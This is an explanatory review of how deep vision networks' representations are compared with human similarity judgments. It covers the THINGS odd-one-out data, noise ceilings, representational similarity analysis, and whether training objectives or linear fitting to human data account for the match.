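# Do training objectives alone give deep networks human-like perceptual representations, or does fitting to human data supply the match?

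## How network representations are compared with human perception

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. A network that works on images passes each picture through a series of layers, and each layer represents the picture as a long list of numbers. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists and neuroscientists have compared these lists with human perception, asking whether pictures that people find alike also have similar lists.

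Most of these networks are trained without human similarity judgments, so a good match with people would suggest that learning a task such as naming objects is enough to organise the visual world roughly as people do. But researchers often fit a network's features to human judgments before scoring it, and the fitted features nearly always score higher. It is then hard to say how much of the match comes from the original training and how much from the fitting.

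"Perceptual" is a slightly loose term here, because research on the question uses two kinds of similarity judgment. When people compare a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, they draw on knowledge about animals as well as on shape and colour. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, call this semantic similarity, and keep the term perceptual similarity for tasks in which people compare an image with a distorted version of itself. A network that matches people on one kind of judgment will not necessarily match them on the other.

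### From image to vector

An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those values, the second layer computes weighted sums of the first layer's results, and so on. Each calculating element is called a unit, and the number it produces for a given image is its activation. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, treat the activations in one layer as a vector of features that describes the image. This vector is the image's representation in that layer. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, the last layer before the output has 4,096 units, so each image becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer gives a different representation, so researchers have to choose which one to compare with people.

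The weights usually start at random values. Training changes them step by step so as to improve some quantity, the training objective. Four objectives recur in this field:

- In classification, the network assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list, and training raises the probability of the correct label.
- In contrastive self-supervision, training pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same photograph (two crops, say) and pushes apart those of different photographs.
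- In reconstruction, the network compresses an image and rebuilds it, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt image.
- In image-text matching, a second network turns captions into vectors, and training brings each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions.

Labels and captions come from people, so the first and last of these objectives draw on a good deal of human knowledge, but neither directly specifies how similar two pictures are.

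The objective is also distinct from the training data, the images a network learns from. Many classifiers learn from a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, drawn from a larger collection called ImageNet. The image-text networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images. If such a network resembles people more than an ImageNet classifier does, the cause may be the captions or the number and variety of the images. Researchers can attribute the difference to the objective only if they compare networks that have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) and learned from the same images.

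### Three ways to collect similarity judgments

Psychologists infer a person's mental representation of a cat from behaviour, chiefly from judgments of similarity, because nobody can record it the way one records a network's activations.

The most direct method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate how similar they are. Peterson and colleagues had online workers rate pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). This method requires many ratings because *n* pictures make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 pictures require 45 ratings and 100 require 4,950 (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012, *Inverse MDS*). A rater's sense of what a 6 means may also drift over a long session, since earlier ratings are no longer in view.

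Kriegeskorte and Mur proposed a faster procedure, the multi-arrangement task. A participant drags small pictures into an area on a screen, placing similar ones close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so each placement conveys many judgments at once. Two dimensions cannot capture every way in which objects may differ, such as kind, size and colour, so the participant then arranges smaller subsets, each spread over the whole area. An algorithm chooses these subsets and tends to regroup items that were first placed close together, because a small placement error distorts a short distance proportionally more than a long one. A second algorithm then combines all the arrangements into one dissimilarity estimate for each pair.

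The third method is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't have to rate how similar two things are on a scale. Each answer shows only that the participant finds one pair more similar than the other two possible pairs. Over many trials, though, researchers can estimate the similarity of two objects from how often people keep them together as the third object changes. The choice is easy for some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but Muttenthaler and colleagues note that it is less clear for a knife, a table and a candelabra.

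An old objection to all these methods is that similarity depends on context. A cat and a dog may seem more alike when a bird is shown with them. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, stress that people constantly adapt their representations to context, whereas a typical network gives each image one fixed vector. Varying the third object at random averages over contexts, which makes the comparison with a fixed vector fairer but discards the real effect of context on human judgment.

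### The THINGS images and judgments

Much of the recent work uses *THINGS*, a collection of photographs built by Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019). They began with about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness. They kept the most concrete nouns, screened these by hand, merged synonyms and separated the meanings of ambiguous words such as "bat", which left 3,228 candidates. Online workers then named a photograph of each, and the researchers dropped candidates that workers named too inconsistently or by a broader term. The result was 1,854 object concepts with 26,107 photographs, at least 12 for each concept. The selection is systematic, but it omits much of what people look at: places such as gardens, people in particular roles such as doctors, and objects recognised by the text on them.

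For the similarity judgments, the researchers used a single photograph of each object. Even so, the 1,854 photographs form about 1.06 billion triplets, far too many to test. The first release contained 1.46 million odd-one-out responses. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 4.70 million, from 12,340 people. The researchers had collected about 5.5 million responses and removed about 15%, from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who gave inconsistent personal details. They use about 4.57 million of the remaining responses to build and test models, and the other 125,000 or so to measure how much people agree.

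Each pair of objects appears together in only about eight triplets on average, despite these large totals. Because every object has only one photograph, the data cannot show whether people were responding to that picture or to the object in general. The instructions told participants to focus on the object but did not specify what should make one object the odd one out.

### Comparing two geometries

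A network represents a stimulus as a vector with thousands of entries, which can't be matched one by one to a person's judgments. Two networks can't be matched unit by unit either, because unit 12 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis, introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), avoids this problem by comparing the distances between stimuli within each representation. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a representation as a set of points in a space, one for each stimulus. The distances between all pairs of points make up its representational geometry.

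A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every pair of items, like the mileage chart in a road atlas. The same items label the rows and columns, the diagonal holds zeros because nothing differs from itself, and the two halves on either side of the diagonal mirror each other. For a network, the entries come from its vectors for the items. Each entry can be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two vectors or one minus their correlation. For people, the entries come from their ratings or arrangements of the items.

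The analysis then correlates the matching entries of the two tables, leaving out the diagonal and the duplicate half. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) generally recommends a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the two tables agree on the order of the pairs from most to least similar. Researchers seldom have reason to expect that doubling a distance in the network will double the dissimilarity that people report.

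Odd-one-out data allow a more direct score. For each set of three images, researchers compute the cosine similarity between each pair of the network's vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The image left out of the most similar pair counts as the network's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of trials in which this image matches the human choice.

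In an invented layer with only two units, a cat produces the activations (1, 1), a dog (1, 3) and a spoon (0, 3). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for cat and dog, 0.71 for cat and spoon, and 0.95 for dog and spoon. The dog and spoon are the most similar pair, which makes the cat the odd one out, whereas most people would presumably choose the spoon.

### Chance and the noise ceiling

With three options, random guessing matches a person's choice on about 33% of trials. The upper limit is below 100% because people disagree with one another. Suppose 25 people judge the same triplet, and 15 choose the first picture, 7 the second and 3 the third. A model that gives one answer for everybody can match at most 60% of the responses, by choosing the first picture.

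The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given that people disagree about some triplets. The researchers estimated it for the first THINGS judgments by collecting 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the resulting limit as 67.22%, with a margin of about one point. Chance accuracy on the odd-one-out task is 33%, so a network that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

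The exact ceiling depends on the sample of triplets and the method. Hebart and colleagues report values between 67.7% and 68.9% for three sets of triplets. They averaged the share of people who gave the most common answer to each triplet, which slightly overstates the ceiling because each person's own response counts toward the most common answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, removed one participant at a time, predicted that person's choice from the majority of the others, and got 67.8%. When the same person saw the same triplet twice within a short session, the two answers agreed about 86% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people, and a model tailored to one person could in principle score well above 67%.

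Representational similarity analysis has its own ceiling, for which Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the average correlation between each participant's matrix and the group's mean matrix. The lower bound is the same average, but with each participant left out of the mean they are compared with. A model that scores below this range could still explain more of the data. If a model reaches the range but the range is low, better data would help more than a better model.

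### Scores with and without fitting

The score described so far is unfitted, and many papers call it zero-shot. Researchers compute similarities from the trained representation without adjusting it, and use human judgments only to evaluate those similarities. The score therefore measures whether the objective, training images and architecture together produce human-like geometry.

Comparing a network with people without fitting it to human data still requires choosing a layer and a measure of similarity. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers, but choosing between only two is very unlikely to produce a match by selection alone. Avitan and Golan make the general point that a model is unlikely to predict people's responses well by accident if no part of it has been fitted to those responses.

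In a linear fit, the researcher leaves the network unchanged but uses human judgments to learn how to stretch, shrink or mix its features before computing similarity. In the invented example, multiplying the first unit's activation by four is enough to make the spoon the odd one out. The cat becomes (4, 1), the dog becomes (4, 3), and the spoon stays at (0, 3). The similarity is now 0.92 for cat and dog, 0.60 for dog and spoon, and 0.24 for cat and spoon. The information that separates animals from cutlery was already in the network's features, but it had too little weight in the similarity calculation.

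The fitted score instead measures whether the network contains features from which human-like geometry can be built. This is worth measuring because the scale of a unit is partly an accident of training, since a later layer can make up for a weak activation with a large weight and still satisfy the objective. Avitan and Golan add that a complete match is unlikely to emerge without fitting, even in a model that processes images much as people do, and that people differ among themselves. On this view, the unfitted score is too harsh because it penalises a network for having the right features in the wrong proportions.

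The objection to fitting is that it can produce much of the match itself. Weighting each of AlexNet's 4,096 features separately takes 4,096 parameters, and a full matrix, which lets every feature mix with every other, takes nearly 17 million. With so many parameters, two networks with quite different geometries may both end up close to the human one, so their fitted scores are weak evidence of which was closer before fitting. Avitan and Golan warn that high accuracy after fitting may not reflect shared representations, even when it is measured on new data.

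Fine-tuning on human judgments changes the weights inside the network so that its similarities move towards people's. Because the change passes through nonlinear layers, it can create features that reweighting the old ones could not. A good score then shows that the network can learn human-like geometry from human examples, but it is weak evidence about the original objective because the judgments have become part of the training. Comparing several networks before and after the same fine-tuning can still be informative. Born and colleagues, for instance, use three networks trained by classification, image-text matching and self-supervision, each in an original and a fine-tuned version.

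### New items and unfamiliar items

Any fit needs to be tested on data it did not use, because it may have only memorised the answers. A held-out test uses new items from the same source. But if researchers set aside odd-one-out triplets at random, the same photographs appear on both sides of the split, and only their combinations are new. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divided the objects into two separate groups, so that the fitted matrix was tested on pictures not used in the fitting.

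Even this is a mild test, because the new pictures are still THINGS photographs. An out-of-distribution test uses items of a different kind, but papers do not always separate two meanings of the term. The items may differ from the images used to train the network. For example, Peterson and colleagues mention that 120 of the 1,000 categories their classifiers had learned were dog breeds, while their animal photographs included no dogs. The items may instead differ from those in the human data used for fitting, as when a matrix fitted to judgments of everyday objects is applied to faces.

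Test data can be new to the fit without being out of distribution for the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues took the matrix they had fitted to THINGS triplets and applied it, unchanged, to judgments from a multi-arrangement task on 118 photographs from ImageNet. Both the images and the task were new to the fit, although the images were still photographs of objects, as in THINGS. For a network trained on ImageNet, they were similar to its training images. Conversely, fitting a photograph-trained network to judgments of some line drawings and testing it on others would be an out-of-distribution test of the network but only a held-out test of the fit.

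Avitan and Golan expect unfamiliar kinds of stimuli to distinguish competing models better than new examples of familiar kinds. They expect controversial stimuli, which are images made so that the models disagree about them, to do better still. Only the first meaning applies to a score computed without fitting, because there are no fitting data for the test to differ from.

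## Animal photographs and everyday objects: the first comparisons of raw and reweighted features

Fitting an image network's features to similarity judgments goes back to a short conference paper about animals, *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2016). Psychologists had mostly tested theories of categorisation on simple artificial stimuli such as coloured shapes, because natural photographs are hard to describe in terms that a theory can use. Peterson and his colleagues hoped that networks could supply these descriptions. For that purpose it hardly matters whether a good match comes from the network's training or from a later adjustment, so their experiments are not ideal for testing what training alone achieves.

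The researchers collected 120 close-up photographs of animals, and 209 online workers rated the similarity of every pair, with ten ratings per pair. The researchers then used three networks trained to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories: CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They took each network's features from the last layer before the category output and measured the similarity of two images with the inner product, which multiplies the images' values on each feature and adds up the products.

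Each network's score is R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the network's similarities account for. Without fitting, R² was 0.32 for CaffeNet, 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.43 for VGG-16. HOG and SIFT, older hand-designed features that record local edges and gradients, together reached 0.008.

The researchers clustered the human ratings and found nine groups that made sense as kinds of animal, nested inside a few larger divisions. The raw network features still placed zebras next to other zebras, but they lacked much of the larger structure.

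### One weight per feature

A classifier's output layer already weights the features below it to score each category. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the features are ingredients rather than a finished representation, and that judging similarity may simply call for different proportions. So they gave every feature its own weight:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here sᵢⱼ is the predicted similarity of images i and j, fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, and wₖ is that feature's weight. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the raw inner product. The formula cannot combine different features, unlike the full-matrix fits of later work.

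Suppose a network has two features, one for roundness and one that is positive for fruit and negative for manufactured things. A lemon has the values (3, 1), a tennis ball (3, −1) and a banana (1, 1). With equal weights, the dot-product similarity is 8 for lemon and ball, 4 for lemon and banana, and 2 for ball and banana, so the banana is the odd one out. Changing only the weights, to 1 and 4, makes the three similarities 5, 7 and −1, and the ball becomes the odd one out. If the network had only the roundness feature, no weight could make the ball the odd one out.

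Finding the weights is a regression problem. Each pair of photographs supplies one row of data, with the average human rating as the outcome and the products fᵢₖfⱼₖ as predictors. CaffeNet and VGG-16 have 4,096 such products and there are only 7,140 pairs, so an ordinary regression would fit much of the noise in the ratings. Ridge regression limits this by minimising

Σ (human rating − predicted similarity)² + λ Σ wₖ²

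The second term penalises large weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and the researchers chose it by six-fold cross-validation. They split the pairs into six groups, fitted the weights on five, predicted the ratings in the sixth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They kept the λ that gave the best predictions.

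With fitted weights, R² rose to 0.69 for CaffeNet, 0.72 for GoogLeNet and 0.84 for VGG-16, and the reweighted features almost completely recovered the missing divisions between kinds of animal. This improvement also depended on the features being reweighted. When the researchers shuffled the feature vectors so that each photograph had another's features, the same regression explained less than 1% of the variance. Reweighted SIFT features reached an R² of only 0.09.

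### Ninety-two everyday objects

Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, asked whether the result extended beyond animals. They used 92 images of people, animals, natural objects and man-made things, each cut out and placed on a grey background. Sixteen participants had each spent an hour on the multi-arrangement task with these images. They compared the participants' judgments with every layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, first with equal weights and then with fitted ones.

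Jozwik and colleagues allowed no negative weights and held out images rather than pairs. They estimated the weights on 84 images and predicted the dissimilarities among the other eight. Peterson and colleagues had held out only pairs, so on average about 99 of each photograph's 119 pairs stayed in the fitting data, and the weights could be fitted to peculiarities of individual photographs. Jozwik and colleagues gave this as a possible reason why their own gains from reweighting were smaller.

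Reweighting improved the late layers of both networks, with two exceptions in VGG-16, but did not help the early and middle layers. The last layer matched people best in each network. No layer reached the noise ceiling, with or without reweighting.

To find out what the networks lacked, the researchers built other models from verbal labels. Fifteen people listed the objects' visible features, such as "eye" or "red", and categories, such as "face" or "animal". Another 14 judged which labels applied to which images. The researchers weighted the resulting 120 feature dimensions and 114 category dimensions by the same kind of regression. AlexNet's last layer outperformed every feature model, and VGG-16's last layer outperformed all but the one that combined every type of feature. Every category model except one limited to very narrow categories, such as "great dane", outperformed every layer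 of both networks. Adding a network layer to the full category model did not improve it.

The category models had a large advantage because people had already identified what each picture showed. Fifteen of the 16 participants also said they had arranged the pictures by category. Even so, the result suggests that the gap between the networks and people lies in the broad groupings that people used. The networks had learned 1,000 labels, many of them narrow, and reweighting did not fully recover those groupings.

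Better classification did not bring a better match either. VGG-16 and AlexNet explained the judgments about equally well, although their error rates on ImageNet's standard measure are 7.4% and 15.4%. VGG-16 had done better than CaffeNet on the animal photographs, and Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the natural backgrounds in those photographs may account for the difference.

### Six image sets

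In 2018 Peterson and colleagues extended their experiment to six sets of 120 photographs each: animals, automobiles (loosely defined), fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various". They collected 428,400 ratings in all. They also added a stricter test in which no photograph appeared in both the fitting and test data. The table gives R² for VGG, the best of their networks on the raw scores. Each value in the column on weights from other sets is the average of the five scores they report for that test set.

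| Image set | Raw | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs | Weights from another set | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

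Reweighting raises the average score from 0.37 to 0.68 when the test pairs are new but the photographs in them were also used for fitting. When the photographs are new as well, the average is 0.49. About three-fifths of the apparent gain therefore depended on using the same photographs for fitting and testing. The raw score for animals also differed between papers, from 0.43 in 2016 to 0.58 in 2018. This may be because the later paper standardised the features first, a step the earlier one does not mention.

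A later replication found a less consistent benefit. Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, repeated the reweighting on the same six sets and tested each fit on 24 photographs left out of it. Reweighting raised the scores for animals (0.61 to 0.71), furniture (0.29 to 0.34) and the mixed set (0.43 to 0.50), made almost no difference for automobiles, and lowered the scores for fruits (0.33 to 0.25) and vegetables (0.32 to 0.27). The results varied considerably depending on which photographs were left out, so the smaller differences may be noise.

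Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights on a different kind of behaviour. They applied them to 120 new photographs each of animals and furniture, and had an algorithm sort these into two, three or four groups using either raw or reweighted similarities. Then 2,880 people learned the groups by trial and error. Reweighting made the groups easier to learn when they came from network features, but harder when they came from HOG and SIFT features. For the network features, the fit had therefore captured something about how people see animals or furniture that carried over to new photographs and a task other than rating.

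### Weights fitted to one set and applied to another

To test the fit out of distribution, Peterson and colleagues applied the weights fitted to each set to the other five. All 30 combinations scored below the raw features. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variance for vegetables, while the raw features explained 27%. The highest score, 0.41, came from applying the mixed set's weights to animals, for which the raw features scored 0.58.

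Fitting weights to all six sets at once doubled the variance explained, from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar scores, from 0.53 to 0.63, for what is described as a test of weights fitted to five sets on the sixth. These scores would be strong evidence of transfer, but they follow the pattern one would expect if each described the five sets used for fitting rather than the one left out. The score for fruits is 0.63, although weights fitted to fruit photographs reach only 0.36 on new photographs of fruit, and the reliability of the fruit ratings is only 0.57. Animals, the easiest set in the other tests, have the lowest score.

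Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) analysed the same ratings in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, and their results add to the doubt. They used a linear fit to compress VGG-19's features into a few dimensions, and six dimensions were enough to reach an R² of 0.60 for animals. But a model fitted to one set again did poorly on the others. A model fitted to all six sets predicted animals, vehicles and the mixed set well, whereas fruits, vegetables and furniture needed more specialised features. Those last three sets have the highest scores in the 2018 leave-one-out figures.

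Peterson and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the narrowness of each image set. Photographs of fruit, for example, cover a small part of the range of possible images, so they reveal the value of only a few features. The researchers also liken the weights to attention, since people may emphasise different properties when comparing fruits than when comparing vehicles.

Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, provide some support for both ideas. For each of the five single-category sets, they searched for the subset of VGG-19's 4,096 features that best matched human judgments. Only one feature appeared in all five subsets, while 1,622 appeared in exactly one. The subsets for fruits and vegetables shared the most features. If people shift their emphasis in this way, no single set of weights will suit every comparison, and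 failure to transfer is not simply a sign of overfitting. But the fitted score for animals then depends on information about which features matter for comparing animals, and that information came from the human ratings, not the network's training.

### How much credit the objective deserves

Peterson and colleagues took the success of such a simple fit as a sign that networks and people may be closer than the raw scores suggest. They argued that if the networks had lacked the right features, closing the gap would have required a nonlinear transformation and either far more human data or a different architecture.

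Tarigopula and colleagues go further and argue that the useful features already have the right proportions but are diluted by irrelevant ones. They deleted features instead of reweighting them, and kept the rest at their original strength. Pruning retained an average of 557 to 830 of the 4,096 features, depending on the image set, and beat ridge reweighting on new photographs in all six sets. The pruned networks still named 56% to 66% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with at most 9% after reweighting, which allowed negative weights. Pruning is still a fit to human data, because human judgments determine which features stay.

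Both arguments concern what the features contain and leave open whether classification training put it there. Neither Peterson and colleagues nor Jozwik and colleagues scored an untrained network, so they could not separate the effects of learning and architecture. The 2018 experiment included BiGAN, a network trained without labels on the same ImageNet photographs to generate images. It matched people less well than the classifiers did, and even less well than HOG and SIFT. This favours classification, but BiGAN also had a different architecture and a representation of only 200 dimensions.

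Later evidence on the same photographs suggests that labels are not essential. In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) compared several networks after pruning them to fit human judgments. VGG classifiers did best overall, but the best network on the mixed set had learned by self-supervision, without labels. They also compared two copies of VGG-16, one trained to classify images from ImageNet and the other images from Ecoset. The two copies predicted human judgments about equally well, both before and after pruning.

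## Millions of odd-one-out judgments: the same networks scored before and after a linear fit

The early reweighting experiments compared only a few networks, which differed in several ways at once. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 networks against 1.46 million odd-one-out judgments of the THINGS photographs, before and after a linear fit. With so many networks, they could pick out groups whose members differed mainly in one respect, such as the training objective or the number of layers.

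### Turning similarities into probabilities

The unfitted score counts how often a network's odd one out, chosen by cosine similarity, matches a person's choice. Such a count is a poor guide for fitting, because a small change to the features usually changes none of the network's choices. So for the fit the researchers turned the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the largest share to the largest number:

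P(k is the odd one out) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Image k is likely to be the odd one out when the other two images, i and j, are very similar. The similarity is the inner product of the two images' vectors, after a matrix W has transformed both:

sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

The fit searches for the W that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log P(the person's choice) + λ Σ (entries of W)²

The first term is small when the n choices people made have high probabilities. The second penalizes large entries, as ridge regression does, and the researchers again chose its strength λ by cross-validation.

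In the lemon, tennis ball and banana example, the raw features give the banana a 0.98 probability of being the odd one out. Applying W = diag(1, 2), which doubles the fruit feature and leaves roundness unchanged, makes the ball the odd one out with a probability of 0.88.

A diagonal matrix like this one can only stretch or shrink features, while the full matrix can also mix them. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, has 2,048 units in the layer before its category output, so its W has about 4.2 million entries.

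With that much freedom, a fit could learn where each photograph belongs, so Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects and not just the triplets. They fitted on two-thirds of the objects and tested on the other third, and repeated this three times. Each time, they had to discard every triplet that mixed the two groups, about two-thirds of the judgments. That left roughly 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing, so W for a ResNet-50 had about ten entries for every triplet used to fit it.

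Avitan and Golan found a flaw in the penalty when they repeated the fit with 20 networks and about 4.5 million judgments. A strong penalty pulls every entry of W towards zero, which can push a network's score below its unfitted level. They instead penalized the distance between W and a multiple of the identity matrix. Such a multiple scales all three similarities equally, which doesn't change the network's choice, so a strong penalty now returns the network to its unfitted answers.

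### Networks that differ in one respect

The table shows some of the scores as percentages. Chance is 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 67.2%. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the unfitted score is the higher of the scores from two layers, the category output and the layer before it. The fitted score always comes from the layer before the output.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Unfitted | Fitted |
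|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classification, ImageNet | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| MobileNet-V2 (1.4) | Classification, ImageNet | 74.7 | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| NASNet-L | Classification, ImageNet | 80.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification, ordinary softmax loss | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification, cosine softmax loss | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Classification, penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 47.7 | 54.2 |
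| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, contrastive | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, contrastive | 66.4 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins, non-contrastive | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, non-contrastive | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text matching, web images | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | Classification, about 3 billion images | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

One group of ResNet-50 networks learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs with different loss functions, the formulas that measure how wrong an answer is. Their ImageNet accuracies are within about a point of one another, but their agreement with people varies much more. The ordinary softmax loss gives an unfitted score of 50.9%. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct category to the others, lowers it to 45.8%. The cosine softmax loss, which scores categories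 by the angle between vectors and ignores their length, reaches 52.8%. The unfitted test also compares angles, which may partly explain this loss's lead.

The 16 networks in a second group share the same loss but differ in architecture. Their ImageNet accuracies range from 71.7% to 80.8%, but their agreement with people after fitting ranges only from 55.0% to 56.1%. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that architecture has essentially no effect.

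That conclusion is too broad, because all 16 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The study also included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Those trained only on ImageNet scored about 37% to 42% before fitting, far below the convolutional classifiers. Their training recipes also differed, so the architecture may not explain the gap, but the controlled comparison can't rule it out.

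Self-supervised networks make a cleaner comparison because all are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are contrastive, meaning they learn to represent altered copies of a photograph similarly and push different photographs apart. Barlow Twins and SwAV also compare altered copies, but they don't explicitly push different photographs apart. The contrastive networks match people about five points better than these two, although they are worse at classifying ImageNet. RotNet and Jigsaw, which learn to undo rotations and solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, match people least well, at just under 40%. Pushing different photographs apart seems to help, perhaps because a similarity judgment also depends on which things are unlike.

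Making a network larger did not raise its score. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers and the same training recipe scored 56.1%, 56.0% and 56.0% after the linear fit.

Training data made a larger difference. Before fitting, small vision transformers scored about six or seven points higher when trained on ImageNet-21K, which has more images and about 21,000 categories, than when trained on the usual 1,000-category set. Because both the images and the labels differ between the two sets, separating their effects requires an experiment that varies only how fine the labels are. The network with the best score before fitting in the table, ViT-G/14, is also a classifier, but it was trained on about three billion images in some 30,000 categories.

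### Better classifiers are not more human-like

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy and unfitted agreement with people correlate at only 0.099. Among the image-text networks the relation is even negative.

Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately are also better at finding the odd one out when category labels define the answer, but not when human judgments do. To check whether the odd-one-out format was unsuited to classifiers, the researchers built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs whose 100 categories belong to 20 broader groups. Two images in each triplet came from the same group and the third from another, so the labels determined the correct answer without human judgment. Accuracy on this task correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70.

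This result counts against the simplest version of the idea that training alone produces human-like geometry, namely that a network grows more human-like as it gets better at its task. Training a network to classify images pushes it to separate leopards from jaguars, but does little to determine whether it places leopards closer to teapots or to bicycles. Networks can classify equally well while arranging the categories differently, and the choice of loss function affects the arrangement.

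### What the fit adds

The fit improved every network in the table. The best image-text networks and ViT-G/14 reached between 60% and 61.5%.

Most of the classifiers' above-chance agreement with human judgments was present before the linear fit. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 17.6 points above chance before the fit and gains 5.1 from it. ViT-G/14 starts at 20.6 points above chance and gains 7.2. CLIP ViT-L/14, an image-text network from OpenAI, starts only 13.4 points above chance, and the fit roughly doubles that by adding 13.9. The study included no untrained network, so some of the agreement before the fit may come from the architecture rather than from training.

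The scores before and after the fit correlate at 0.774, so a network that matches people well before fitting tends to match them well afterward too. The fit therefore does not simply replace what training produced.

Despite the correlation, some networks change rank considerably. Before fitting, AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate classifier in the table, matches human judgments better than CLIP ViT-L/14 does. After fitting, it is nearly seven points behind, so the choice between them as a model of human similarity depends on which score is used.

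Muttenthaler and colleagues also report that the linear fit shrinks the differences between objectives. For instance, the gap between the cosine softmax loss and the penalty on large outputs falls from 5.2 points to 2.5. Where the fit narrows a gap, the weaker network probably already had much of the relevant information but weighted it wrongly. The fitted scores then understate how differently the two objectives had arranged the images.

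The contrastive networks are an exception. On average, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 lead Barlow Twins and SwAV by 5.2 points before the fit and by 5.0 after it. Reweighting and mixing the features barely narrows the gap, which suggests that the non-contrastive networks lack some of the information people use, or hold it in a form that a linear fit cannot extract. This comparison is probably the study's best evidence that an objective affects what information a network learns, not just how strongly the network represents it.

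Networks with completely different training objectives can also have almost equal scores after the linear fit. ViT-G/14, which learned from labels, and the image-text networks, which learned from captions, are an example. This near-tie worried Avitan and Golan enough that they used simulated participants to test whether fitted scores can identify the right network at all.

### The remaining gap

Even the best fitted networks score below both the ceiling of 67.2% and VICE, which reaches about 64%. VICE is a statistical model that learns a short list of numbers for each photograph directly from the judgments. It never processes an image, so it can't be applied to a photograph that was missing from its data. VICE learned from judgments of all the photographs, whereas the fitted networks had to predict judgments of new ones, and this advantage may explain part of VICE's three-point lead.

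More data of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap. The image-text networks learned from datasets of very different sizes, but their fitted scores are similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that training may need an additional form of supervision.

They also used VICE to see where the networks went wrong. VICE describes the photographs with 45 dimensions, most of which have an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or a vehicle. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why two of the images belonged together. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' features, but sports-related and royal objects were harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet.

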